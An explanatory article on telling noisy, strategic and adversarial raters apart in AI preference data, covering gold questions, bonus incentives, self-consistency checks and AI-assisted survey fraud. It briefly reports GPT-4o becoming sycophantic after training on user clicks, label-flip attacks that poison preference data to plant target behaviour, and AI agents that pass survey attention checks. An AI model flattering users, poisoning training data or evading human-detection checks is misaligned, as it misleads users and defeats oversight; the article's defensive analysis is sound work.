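# Diagnosing whether bad preference feedback is noisy, strategic or adversarial

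## Preference feedback and the ways it goes bad

Preference feedback records which of two AI responses people think is better. The person judging is a *rater*, and a single judgment that response A beats response B for a given prompt is a *preference label*. Developers rely on this feedback because much of what they want from a model, such as a helpful tone or a well-judged refusal, is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for the reward function that nobody knows how to write.

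A preference label may be bad because the rater was tired, clicked at random to finish sooner, wanted a particular product to win, or was trying to sabotage the model. Any of these can produce a label for B where most people would choose A, but so can a careful rater who prefers B. A single label is almost never enough to identify the cause, so any diagnosis has to rest on patterns across many labels.

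### Collecting the labels

Companies that train models pay for many of their labels. Anthropic states in the system card released with Claude Opus 4.8 that it engages workers through data work platforms for tasks including "preference selection". ConductAtlas, a catalogue of companies' policies, reproduces the passage. The platforms manage these workers much as other employers do. One vendor for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of paid labels, was Translated, which pays active raters at least their local minimum wage and lets them appeal against bad reviews and ratings. A paid rater therefore has a work history and could be harmed by a wrong accusation.

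Volunteers also supply labels, most famously on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names after the vote, ignores any votes cast after the reveal, and lets people vote as often as they like. The votes determine a public leaderboard, which lists a model once its rating has settled. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says this takes at least 1,000 votes. Developers also receive some of the feedback to improve their models, according to Arena's *How It Works*, so a vote can influence training as well as ranking.

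Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) report in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that Arena had collected about two million votes by October 2024. Arena screens for bots and limits how many votes one internet address can cast in a day, but Zhao and colleagues point out that such filters catch bots better than they catch careless people. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public vote files do not identify the voter and that one person may have cast many of the votes. Most tests of a rater require knowing which labels came from the same person. Arena can at least group votes by internet address, which researchers with only the public files cannot do.

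A third source is the ordinary chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These clicks rate one response instead of comparing two, but developers can train on them in much the same way, and they were involved in the best-documented failure of user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, partly with a new reward signal from such clicks. The model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Such feedback can mislead a developer even when every rater is careful and sincere, so testing individual raters would not have caught the problem.

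### From labels to scores

Developers usually train on preference labels with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, raters compare responses. Where several raters saw the same pair, the developer then combines their judgments, for instance by majority. Next, the developer uses the results to train a *reward model*, which can score any response. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

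Either way, the developer pools each rater's labels with everyone else's, and often with AI-generated data as well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this makes it nearly impossible to judge a rater by how the finished model performs. The evidence has to come from the labels and from how the rater produced them.

Reward models and leaderboards mostly share one piece of statistics, the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952. It gives each response a hidden score (on a leaderboard, each AI model has one), and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores, a and b:

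P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, which rises towards 100% as the gap widens. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) contrasts this with naively averaging each language model's win rate, which would overrate a model that happened to face weak opponents. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the text of the prompt and response, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen.

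Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's overall ranking for 16–22 November 2026 with 1527 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 stood 22nd with 1488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Arena borrows its scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap of 39 points equals about 0.22 in the units of the formula. That gives odds of exp(0.22), or about 1.25 to 1, so the leader should win about 56% of votes against Kimi K3. With margins this small, a modest number of votes biased in the same direction can reorder a good part of the table. Anyone can refit the ratings on the votes that Arena releases, using LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboard.

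The formula assumes one stable score per response, but real preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and have several dimensions, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. It also has no term for the rater, so it treats every label as an equally sincere draw from the same population, an assumption that bad feedback violates.

### What drives the errors

A *noisy rater* makes errors that have no aim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, names fatigue, instructions, expertise and interface design among the things that make human judgments vary. Liu and colleagues model the simplest case with a single number, the *commitment level* η (the Greek letter eta), which is the share of pairs that a rater judges with care. On the remaining pairs the rater flips a coin. If a fraction p of careful raters would choose A, then

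P(the rater chooses A) = η × p + (1 − η) / 2

If 90% of careful raters choose A on a given pair, a rater with η = 0.4 chooses A with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66%. The coin flips move the result towards 50% but not past it, so A still wins in the long run, and collecting more labels can overcome this sort of noise. On close pairs, the number of labels needed for the same certainty grows roughly as 1/η², so this rater would have to give about six times as many.

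Innocent errors can also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels in this way. For example, a tired rater might start choosing whichever answer is shorter. This bias is unintentional, but averaging over more labels from equally tired people will not remove it, though clearer instructions or shorter shifts might.

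A *strategic rater* makes errors because the payment rule or the method of combining labels makes it pay. This covers two rather different people.

Some raters want to save effort. Reading two long answers carefully takes minutes and flipping a coin takes a second, but both earn the same if nobody checks. Economists call this moral hazard, because the company cannot see the quality of the work and the rater has to put in the effort to provide it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat η as something the rater chooses. An effort-saver and an exhausted rater who both have η = 0.4 produce statistically identical labels, but they should respond differently to a change in the terms of the work. A bonus for work that passes checks gives the effort-saver a reason to read more carefully, and does little for someone who is worn out or lacks the expertise.

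The other strategic rater works hard and cares about the outcome. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their real opinion. Suppose three people each give a response 5 and a fourth thinks it deserves 7. An honest 7 brings the average to 5.5, while a dishonest 10 brings it to 6.25, closer to what the fourth person wanted. Raters who choose between two responses can't exaggerate like that, but they can still report the wrong winner on the pairs that matter to them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport to move the trained model towards their own preferences, and prove that a single such rater can ruin the result in the worst case. The temptation to misreport depends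 on knowing how ratings are combined, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic agents "once they understand the aggregation rule".

An *adversarial rater* labels to damage the system or plant a chosen behaviour in it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes random noise in preference data from attacks that flip a small, carefully selected set of labels to push the trained model towards a target. Such an attacker has a strong incentive to label the remaining pairs well.

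The steering rater and the attacker both lie on purpose, and the distinction between them is not sharp. A useful test is whether better rules would make them honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for ways of combining labels that make honesty a rater's best strategy. They distinguish this from work on adversarial corruption, where researchers assume that some fraction of the data is bad and try to train well regardless. By this test, some behaviour that researchers call adversarial is steering. Zhao and colleagues, who sort poor votes into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary ones, describe an adversary who wants a favoured model to climb the leaderboard. That person would have no reason to lie if lying did not help the model.

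The fourth explanation is the *honest dissenter*, who is careful and truthful but has different preferences from the majority, so their labels aren't errors. For example, one person values a detailed answer that another finds long-winded. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets, but they stress that preference pairs typically have no true label, so part of that "noise" is probably dissent.

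Whether dissent is a problem depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. If raters only extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, the designers can treat disagreement as noise and overrule it. If raters provide evidence about what a community thinks, the spread of opinion is what the developer is trying to measure. If raters have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, a developer who discards the minority view needs a justification that doesn't rest on accuracy. I doubt a quality-control team can classify a dissenter correctly without first deciding which role it wants raters to have.

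### Why the diagnosis matters

Noisy feedback can be fixed with more labels or better instructions. Strategic feedback requires different incentives. Raters who save effort need checks and bonuses, while raters who lie to steer the model need a way of combining labels that rewards lying less. The developer has to remove attackers and their labels. Sincere disagreement requires none of these remedies, although a developer may well decide to model it instead of averaging it away.

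The wrong remedy can do more harm than none. A developer who responds to an attack by collecting more labels from the same crowd may collect more malicious labels. A bonus for agreeing with other raters encourages those who skip reading to save effort to read, but it also encourages dissenters to hide their views. If the developer excludes everyone who disagrees too often, the remaining raters will agree closely, but the model will learn the majority's tastes, and nothing in the remaining data would reveal the loss.

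### Six imaginary raters

The table illustrates these differences with six invented raters. We assume that most careful raters favour the same response in each pair, which we call the better one. The last column gives the share of each rater's labels that go against the better response.

| Rater | How they label | Labels against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | Always picks the better response | 0% |
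| Careless rater | Attends to 40% of pairs (η = 0.4) and flips a coin on the rest | 30% |
| Dissenter | Careful, but holds a minority view on 20% of pairs | 20% |
| Steering rater | Honest except on the 10% of pairs where a rival of their favourite appears, which they mark down | up to 10% |
| Inverter | Always reports the opposite of their judgment | 100% |
| Targeted attacker | Honest except on the 5% of pairs that touch a chosen theme | up to 5% |

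The "up to" is needed because the steering rater tells the truth by accident whenever the rival really was worse, and the attacker may do something similar. The careful rater is idealised, since real careful raters disagree on close pairs. The inverter could be a saboteur or someone who has misread which button means "better".

The targeted attacker goes against the majority only slightly more often than the careful rater, and much less often than the honest dissenter. Any cut-off on accuracy that removes the attacker therefore also removes the steering rater, the dissenter and the careless rater. Telling them apart takes other kinds of evidence, and a signal separates two explanations only if they predict different values for it.

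The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. A label against the majority has probability 0.30 for the careless rater and 0.20 for the dissenter, a ratio of 1.5 in favour of carelessness. A label with the majority has probabilities 0.70 and 0.80, a ratio of 0.875, which slightly favours dissent. If the labels are independent, the ratios multiply. Ten labels, three of them against the majority, give 1.5³ × 0.875⁷, or about 1.3, which is very weak evidence of carelessness. A hundred labels in the same proportion give about 17, which is reasonably strong evidence, although how convincing it is also depends on how common careless raters and dissenters are.

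More data helps only where the ratio differs from one. Outside the attacker's chosen theme, a targeted attacker gives the same labels as a careful rater, so even a thousand correct answers there don't help distinguish the two. Close pairs are similarly unhelpful for detecting carelessness. When p = 0.5, η drops out of the formula for the commitment level, and the rater chooses A half the time whether they read every word or none. Most pairs were close to p = 0.5 in three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, so much of a check on randomly chosen pairs would be on pairs that do little to separate careful raters from careless ones.

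## Gold questions: testing raters on pairs with a known answer

The most direct way to test a rater is to ask for a judgment the developer can already check. A *gold question* is a pair of responses with a known winner, which the developer hides among ordinary work. For instance, one response might say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the other that it is Sydney.

Experts can pick gold pairs by hand. A developer can also reuse pairs on which earlier raters agreed unanimously, or create a pair by damaging a good response, for example by inserting a factual error. The developer then places the gold pairs at random positions in the rater's queue, in the same format as the other pairs. The better response should appear on the left about half the time, because otherwise a rater who always clicks the same button could score well without reading. The developer compares the number of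 correct answers with a pass mark. Raters who fall short may lose a bonus, get more training or receive no further work.

Survey researchers use a simpler test called an *attention check*, in which the question contains an instruction such as "select the first option". Passing one shows that the person read the instruction, but it is very weak evidence that they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

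### What a score reveals

Almost every careful rater picks the better response on a clear pair, so we can treat their accuracy there as 100%. The careless rater from the earlier table (η = 0.4) then has an expected score of 70%. For any commitment level η the expected score s is η + (1 − η)/2, so a developer can work backwards from the score:

η = 2s − 1

A rater who scores 70% on the gold pairs has an estimated η of 0.4, and one who scores 50% has an estimated η of zero. Twenty gold pairs give only a rough estimate, since the standard error on η for the rater who scores 70% is about 0.2.

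The next table shows how the six imaginary raters, and one who guesses on every pair, would do on a test of 20 gold pairs with a pass mark of 18. In the third column, the gold pairs avoid the topics on which a rater dissents or lies. In the last column, those topics come up as often as they do in ordinary work.

| Rater | Expected score out of 20, topics avoided | Chance of passing, topics avoided | Chance of passing, topics included |
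|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Careless rater (η = 0.4) | 14 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Pure guesser (η = 0) | 10 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Dissenter | 20 | 100% | 21% |
| Steering rater | 20 | 100% | at least 68% |
| Inverter | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted attacker | 20 | 100% | at least 92% |

A score near 50% points to guessing, but a rater who scores far below 50% must be recognising the better response to avoid it so reliably. On a test of 20 pairs, a guesser gets four or fewer right about 0.6% of the time, and gets all 20 wrong about once in a million tests. The likely causes of such a low score are deliberate inversion and a misread instruction, which the score alone can't distinguish. Explaining the instruction again might distinguish them, since a rater who had confused the buttons should then score close to 100%.

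A high score is good evidence against carelessness, but it doesn't rule out selective misreporting. If the gold pairs avoid the relevant topics, the dissenter, the steering rater and the targeted attacker all get full marks. Including those topics may be worse, because nearly four in five dissenters then fail, compared with at most 8% of targeted attackers, so the test mostly removes honest people. The test could work better against a steering rater if the developer guesses what they are steering towards and adds pairs in which the suspected rival's response is plainly better, which an honest dissenter should usually get right.

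In practice, careful raters also make occasional mistakes. If they get 95% of gold pairs right, about 8% of them score below 18 out of 20, which means many false alarms for a company with thousands of raters. Lowering the pass mark to 16 reduces this to 0.3%, but then 24% of careless raters pass too. Asking more questions reduces both errors. With 50 gold pairs and a pass mark of 43, fewer than 1% of careful raters fail and fewer than 1% of careless raters pass. However, the developer then pays for 50 labels per rater that add nothing to the training data.

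### Letting a reward model choose the pairs

Finding gold pairs by hand is slow. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose that an existing reward model should do most of it. For each unlabelled pair, the reward model predicts the probability p̂ that a person would prefer the first response. The method then computes

certainty = 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

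which is 0 when the model has no idea and close to 1 when it is nearly sure either way. The pairs with the highest certainty become the gold questions, ideally after human experts have thrown out the doubtful ones.

A gold question needs an answer that is certain, because otherwise a careful rater with a different opinion could be marked wrong. It should also resemble ordinary items, because a rater who can spot the gold questions can answer those carefully and neglect the rest.

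Liu, Cai and colleagues tested whether a reward model's certainty is a good guide by comparing its predictions with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the labels on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Two smaller reward models gave similar results. This is encouraging, but some of the datasets make agreement rather easy. GPT-4 rated the responses in one of them, so matching those labels doesn't show agreement with people. In another, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

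Even 90% agreement is low for an answer key. If careful raters disagreed with the key on one gold pair in ten, they would average 18 out of 20, and about a third of them would miss a pass mark of 18. Some of the mismatches must be errors in the recorded labels, so the key is better than it looks, but experts still need to review the candidate pairs.

The same researchers then tried gold questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Each rater saw nine pairs from a safety dataset and chose the safer response in each. Seven were ordinary pairs and two were tests. For 45 raters, the tests were gold pairs, for which a reward model assigned the recorded winner a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. All the raters knew that a bonus worth half the base payment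 depended on passing the tests.

The researchers compared accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs between raters who passed both tests and raters who failed at least one:

| Type of test | Raters in the condition | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold pairs | 45 | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| "Select this response" instructions | 45 | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

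Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that real gold pairs are better at identifying good raters. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each rater judged seven ordinary pairs, so one wrong answer lowers a rater's score by 14 points. Even if the split between passing and failing raters had been the most informative one possible, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two gaps by about 5 points, more than the observed difference of 4. The 11-point gap is more convincing by itself, and suggests that failing a real gold pair predicts worse work elsewhere.

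Two questions are also very few. A pure guesser passes both 25% of the time, the careless rater 49%, and a careful rater with 95% accuracy 90%. The careful rater is therefore only 1.8 times as likely to pass as the careless one, while the careless rater is about 5 times as likely to fail. For real use, the paper recommends a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

The researchers needed a way to measure accuracy, so they chose all seven ordinary pairs to have fairly clear answers too. We can therefore learn about carelessness from the results, but little about dissenters or raters with an agenda.

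### Why a bonus pulls effort down to the pass mark

Developers often tie pay to gold questions, for example by adding a bonus to the base wage for raters who pass. Raters who want to save effort may then do only enough to earn the bonus, and the theoretical half of the paper analyzes what happens when they do.

If a rater's commitment level η stays constant and comfortably above the pass mark, adding gold questions makes the estimate of η more precise, and the chance of failing by bad luck falls exponentially with the number of questions n. Statisticians normally count on both effects when they add observations.

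A strategic rater reacts to the added precision. With 400 gold questions, bad luck is unlikely to sink anyone who is clearly above the mark, so the extra effort buys almost nothing. The rater relaxes until the remaining risk of losing the bonus is just worth the effort saved. If B is the bonus, τ (tau) is the pass mark, c is the cost of a little more commitment and φ is the height of the bell curve, then this happens where

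B × √n × φ(√n × (η − τ)) = c

The left side is what the rater gains in expected bonus from a little more commitment. The factor √n grows with n, so φ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n to keep the two sides equal. For a bell curve, the rater's margin η − τ then shrinks roughly as √(log n / n). The chance of failing is the area in the tail of the curve beyond that margin, which is about 1/√(n log n). When failures are rare, the variance of a pass-or-fail result nearly equals the chance of failing, so it shrinks at the same slow rate.

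To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the pass mark is η = 0.6, a single gold question measures η with a standard error of 1, and the whole bonus would just compensate the rater for the effort of going from no commitment to full commitment.

| Gold questions | η the strategic rater chooses | Their chance of failing | Chance of failing if η had stayed at 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
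| 25 | 0.84 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.77 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 400 | 0.70 | 2.1% | about one in a million |

With 16 times as many gold questions, the developer gets a less careful rater. The extra questions still help because they let the developer control the level of effort raters settle at. A company that wants η = 0.8 should set the pass mark only slightly below 0.8 and shouldn't expect raters to exceed the pass mark by much.

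The failures that remain also cost the company money, because a rater who dislikes risk wants higher pay when a bonus partly depends on luck. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's loss, compared with being able to observe effort directly, shrinks at the same 1/√(n log n) rate. Paying a small amount for each correct gold answer makes the loss shrink faster, at a rate of 1/n, but gives the company less control over how much effort raters choose.

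The distribution of gold scores might therefore help distinguish effort-saving from exhaustion. Effort-savers who know the pass mark should cluster a little above it, whereas tired raters have no reason to. With 20 gold questions per rater, one person's score is far too noisy to show the difference, but the clustering might be visible across a few hundred raters.

### Questions without a right answer

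Gold questions come from tasks such as labelling photographs, where a picture either contains a cat or doesn't. Many preference pairs have no such correct answer. In an appendix, Liu, Cai and colleagues list pairs from a public dataset for which they could not say which response was better. In one, the prompt is a request for the history of the bed, and both responses run from simple early platforms to adjustable modern beds, so a rater could prefer either without making a mistake.

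Leaving such pairs out of the gold set is sensible, but it brings the two criteria into conflict. Most pairs in several public datasets are close, so a gold set of unusually clear pairs doesn't resemble ordinary work. A rater could answer the obvious pairs correctly with little effort, choose at random on pairs that take thought, and still pass nearly every gold question. The formula η = 2s − 1 would then give a commitment level near 1, because it assumes that raters are equally careful on easy and hard pairs.

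A reward model learns from earlier raters, so its certainty about a pair also depends partly on how strongly they favoured a certain kind of answer. If they nearly always preferred long answers with headings, the model will be very certain about pairs in which only one response is long and has headings. A gold set chosen by the model's certainty tests whether new raters share that taste. The minority who like short answers would fail, and the developer would record their dissent as carelessness. Liu and colleagues point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that checking raters against one expert's labels has a similar problem, since raters legitimately differ.

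The correct answer to a gold question can also depend on the criterion raters use. One pair in the Prolific experiment concerned ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. The first response denied that any legal way existed. The second listed several, starting with works in the public domain, which are free to use. A rater choosing the safer response would probably pick the first, but one choosing the more accurate response might well pick the second. Gold questions about facts, arithmetic or obedience to an explicit instruction in the prompt avoid most of this problem, but they are less informative about a rater's judgment of tone or helpfulness.

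Gold questions also wear out, because raters can learn to recognise them, particularly when a small set stays in use for a long time.

Developers can't insert gold questions on platforms where people write their own prompts, such as Arena or chatbots that occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025) suggest a statistical substitute in *Users as Annotators*. The platform generates one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. No single pair has a known answer, but attentive users should choose the stronger model more often. If fully attentive users choose it in a share μ (mu) of comparisons, the earlier formula for the commitment level applies, with μ in place of p. With μ = 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and the careless rater does so 58% of the time. This signal is much weaker than that from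 a clear gold pair, so measuring η equally well for the careless rater takes about seven times as many labels. Users of a popular chatbot may supply that many through ordinary use.

The drawback is that different values of η and μ can produce the same choices. Cai and Li give the example of a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6, who chooses the same way as a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. They mostly deal with this by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert-labelled pairs. But if μ is assumed to be the same for everyone, someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, or who asks about a subject on which the two models are equally good, will look like someone clicking at random.

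### When an AI answers for the rater

Everything so far assumes that the person being paid does the rating. A rater who hands the work to a chatbot is acting strategically to save effort, but the chatbot's answers may score like a careful rater's. Attention checks assume that a correct answer requires human attention, which is no longer true.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of data-quality checks over 6,000 trials, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. This doesn't take an advanced model. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, tested agents built on three small open models that can run on a single machine. The agents passed the attention checks embedded in the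 survey pages in all 600 runs.

These results are about surveys, but gold preference pairs are probably no harder for an AI. They may be easier if a reward model chose them, because this method selects pairs where an AI is already almost certain of the human answer, and a rater's chatbot is likely to agree with it. The problem is then the close pairs, where the labels reflect the chatbot's preferences instead of the rater's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that survey data from people who consult an AI look human but contain systematic distortions from the model. Many raters using the same chatbot would also share the same bias, so collecting more labels wouldn't average it away.

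How often this happens is disputed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI-written answers. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants in the basic survey on Prolific and 83.7% of those who took the same survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. Both groups had approval rates above 98%, so a good work history was little protection against AI use.

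Only 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three commercial chatbots that the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin think that some people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading them. If so, questions with known answers still catch many people who use AI this way, but not those who delegate everything to it.

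Full delegation may still be uncommon. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) stresses that building an agent that passes the checks doesn't show that such agents are widely used. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, whereas the chatbots that the researchers ran on the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, therefore suspects that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots, which gold questions would catch easily.

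Prolific funded the study, employs Gordon and built the detector. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have ties to Prolific, reply that Westwood's warning overstates the case. They disagree partly because Westwood showed what an agent can do, while the Prolific study estimated how many are active. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that results varied widely across the seven platforms tested, so a developer can't safely apply one platform's rate to another. These estimates could soon be out of date, because agents that operate a web browser have become much easier to obtain since 2025.

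The proposed replacements mostly examine how a person produced an answer instead of whether it was right. One example is Prolific's detector, called an authenticity check. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports 100% accuracy in internal tests. According to Retraction Watch, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. That is a strong result, but 124 surveys are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%, which would wrongly flag about 100 people in a pool of 5,000.

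Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes and looked for participants who copied text out of the survey and pasted long passages in. They also asked people directly whether they had used AI, promising that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8% admitted to it, while nobody on Prolific did. Simple open questions were surprisingly useful. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users wrote something like "sphere", while most others wrote "round" or "circle". None of this is proof, since the researchers had no independent record of who had used AI. Any of these habits could also change with the next generation of models.

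Preventing the behaviour was harder than noticing it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but 29.4% of the responses were irrelevant or were answers like "yes" to open questions, apparently because the people who had relied on a chatbot still weren't reading.

Detectors that judge only the text are becoming less effective. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors readily catch naive AI use but perform closer to chance when an agent plays a consistent invented person. Combining behavioural traces from across a respondent's answers raised the average AUROC by 0.14 over the best existing detector. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random AI respondent as more suspicious than a random human, and guessing scores 0.5.

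Most of these methods have less data to use in preference labelling, because a rater's entire answer may be one click. A developer could ask for a written reason on a sample of pairs, which would provide some text and typing to examine but would slow down honest raters, who would write the reasons themselves.

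## Repeated questions and preference cycles: testing raters against themselves

Many preference pairs have no correct answer, so a developer can't use them as gold questions. But the developer can still use them to look for carelessness by comparing a rater's labels with one another. A rater who chooses A the first time they see a pair and B the second has either changed their mind or wasn't paying attention. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a *preference cycle*, which no ranking of the three responses can explain.

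### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues propose a test they call self-consistency monitoring. The developer puts a random sample of a rater's pairs back into the queue and calculates the share that get the same label both times, which is the rater's *self-consistency rate*.

In their model, this rate depends on the rater's commitment level η. Two labels chosen by coin flip match half the time. Two careful labels match unless the rater changes their mind, and the model writes the chance of that as δ/2. If δ (delta) is 0, careful labels never change, and if δ is 1, they match no more often than coin flips do. Together this gives

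P(the labels match) = η × (1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0, the careless rater from the earlier tables (η = 0.4) matches on 70% of repeats. This assumes that a rater who ignored a pair the first time also ignores it the second time, which might be true of someone who skips every long response. If attention instead lapses independently on each showing, the rater reads the pair carefully both times in only 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). In the other 84%, at least one label is a coin flip, so half of them match, and the overall match rate is 58%. This is equivalent to setting δ = 1 − η = 0.6 in the formula.

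This makes it hard to infer a rater's effort from their self-consistency rate. A rate of 58% means η = 0.16 if δ is 0, but η = 0.4 if attention lapses independently each time. The rate is therefore better for comparing raters who did similar work than for measuring any one rater's effort.

The test needs no right answer because the formula doesn't contain p, the share of careful raters who choose A. A dissenter with settled views gives the same answer on every repeat, like a careful rater in the majority. Ten repeats that all match favour dissent over carelessness by about 35 to 1 (1/0.7¹⁰). If the dissenter changes their mind on one pair in ten, the ratio is still about 12 to 1. Checking ten labels against the majority, as in the earlier example, hardly separates dissenters from careless raters.

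Liu and colleagues also compare repeats with an audit, in which an expert labels some of the rater's pairs. Agreement with the expert depends on η in the same way, except that a number c̄ takes the place of 1 − δ. For a single pair it is

c = 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2)

where q is the chance that the expert chooses A, and c̄ is the average over all pairs. Repeats are more informative when 1 − δ is greater than c̄. Suppose p and q are both 0.7, so that c is 0.16, and that careful raters change their minds on 10% of pairs, so that 1 − δ is 0.8. The number of pairs needed falls with the square of this quantity, so the developer needs about 25 times fewer repeats than expert labels.

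However, this advantage depends on why p is 0.7. If 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, everyone repeats their own choice and δ is small. But if everyone is torn and chooses A 70% of the time, two careful labels from one person match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Then 1 − δ is also 0.16, and the advantage over the audit disappears. Liu and colleagues argue that δ should be small for a committed rater, but δ still has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between tasks.

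### How often people change their minds

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, found discouragingly low agreement between raters' first and second judgments. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with personal facts about them and one without, so nobody else could have supplied the right label. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%.

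The careless rater would do about as well. If the ten participants were paying full attention, δ was 0.64, which is far from small. The sample is so small that chance alone gives a range of roughly 57% to 79%, even before accounting for the labels coming from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", which may have turned some weak preferences into mismatches that a forced choice would have avoided. Still, an AI had screened the pairs for substantial differences between the two answers, so participants weren't choosing between near-copies.

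Participants kept the preferences they had first called strong more often than those they had called slight (34 of 46 versus 17 of 29). The difference could easily be luck in a sample this small, but one would expect strong preferences to be more stable. The researchers went on to test their reward model only on the strong preferences.

People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original, which would happen only about half the time if scores were random. But agreement between raters on overall similarity was modest, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each rater applied a consistent standard,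 but standards differed between raters, which is the pattern honest dissent should produce. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

A developer therefore can't simply reuse another project's threshold for self-consistency. A rate of 80% might be excellent when raters choose between two personalised answers, but poor when they choose between a correct and an incorrect sum.

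### Conflicting scores in two public datasets

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that much of what developers record as preference isn't preference. They looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's scores for how harmful prompts were. Both use scales of about 100 points. They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a conflict whenever the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

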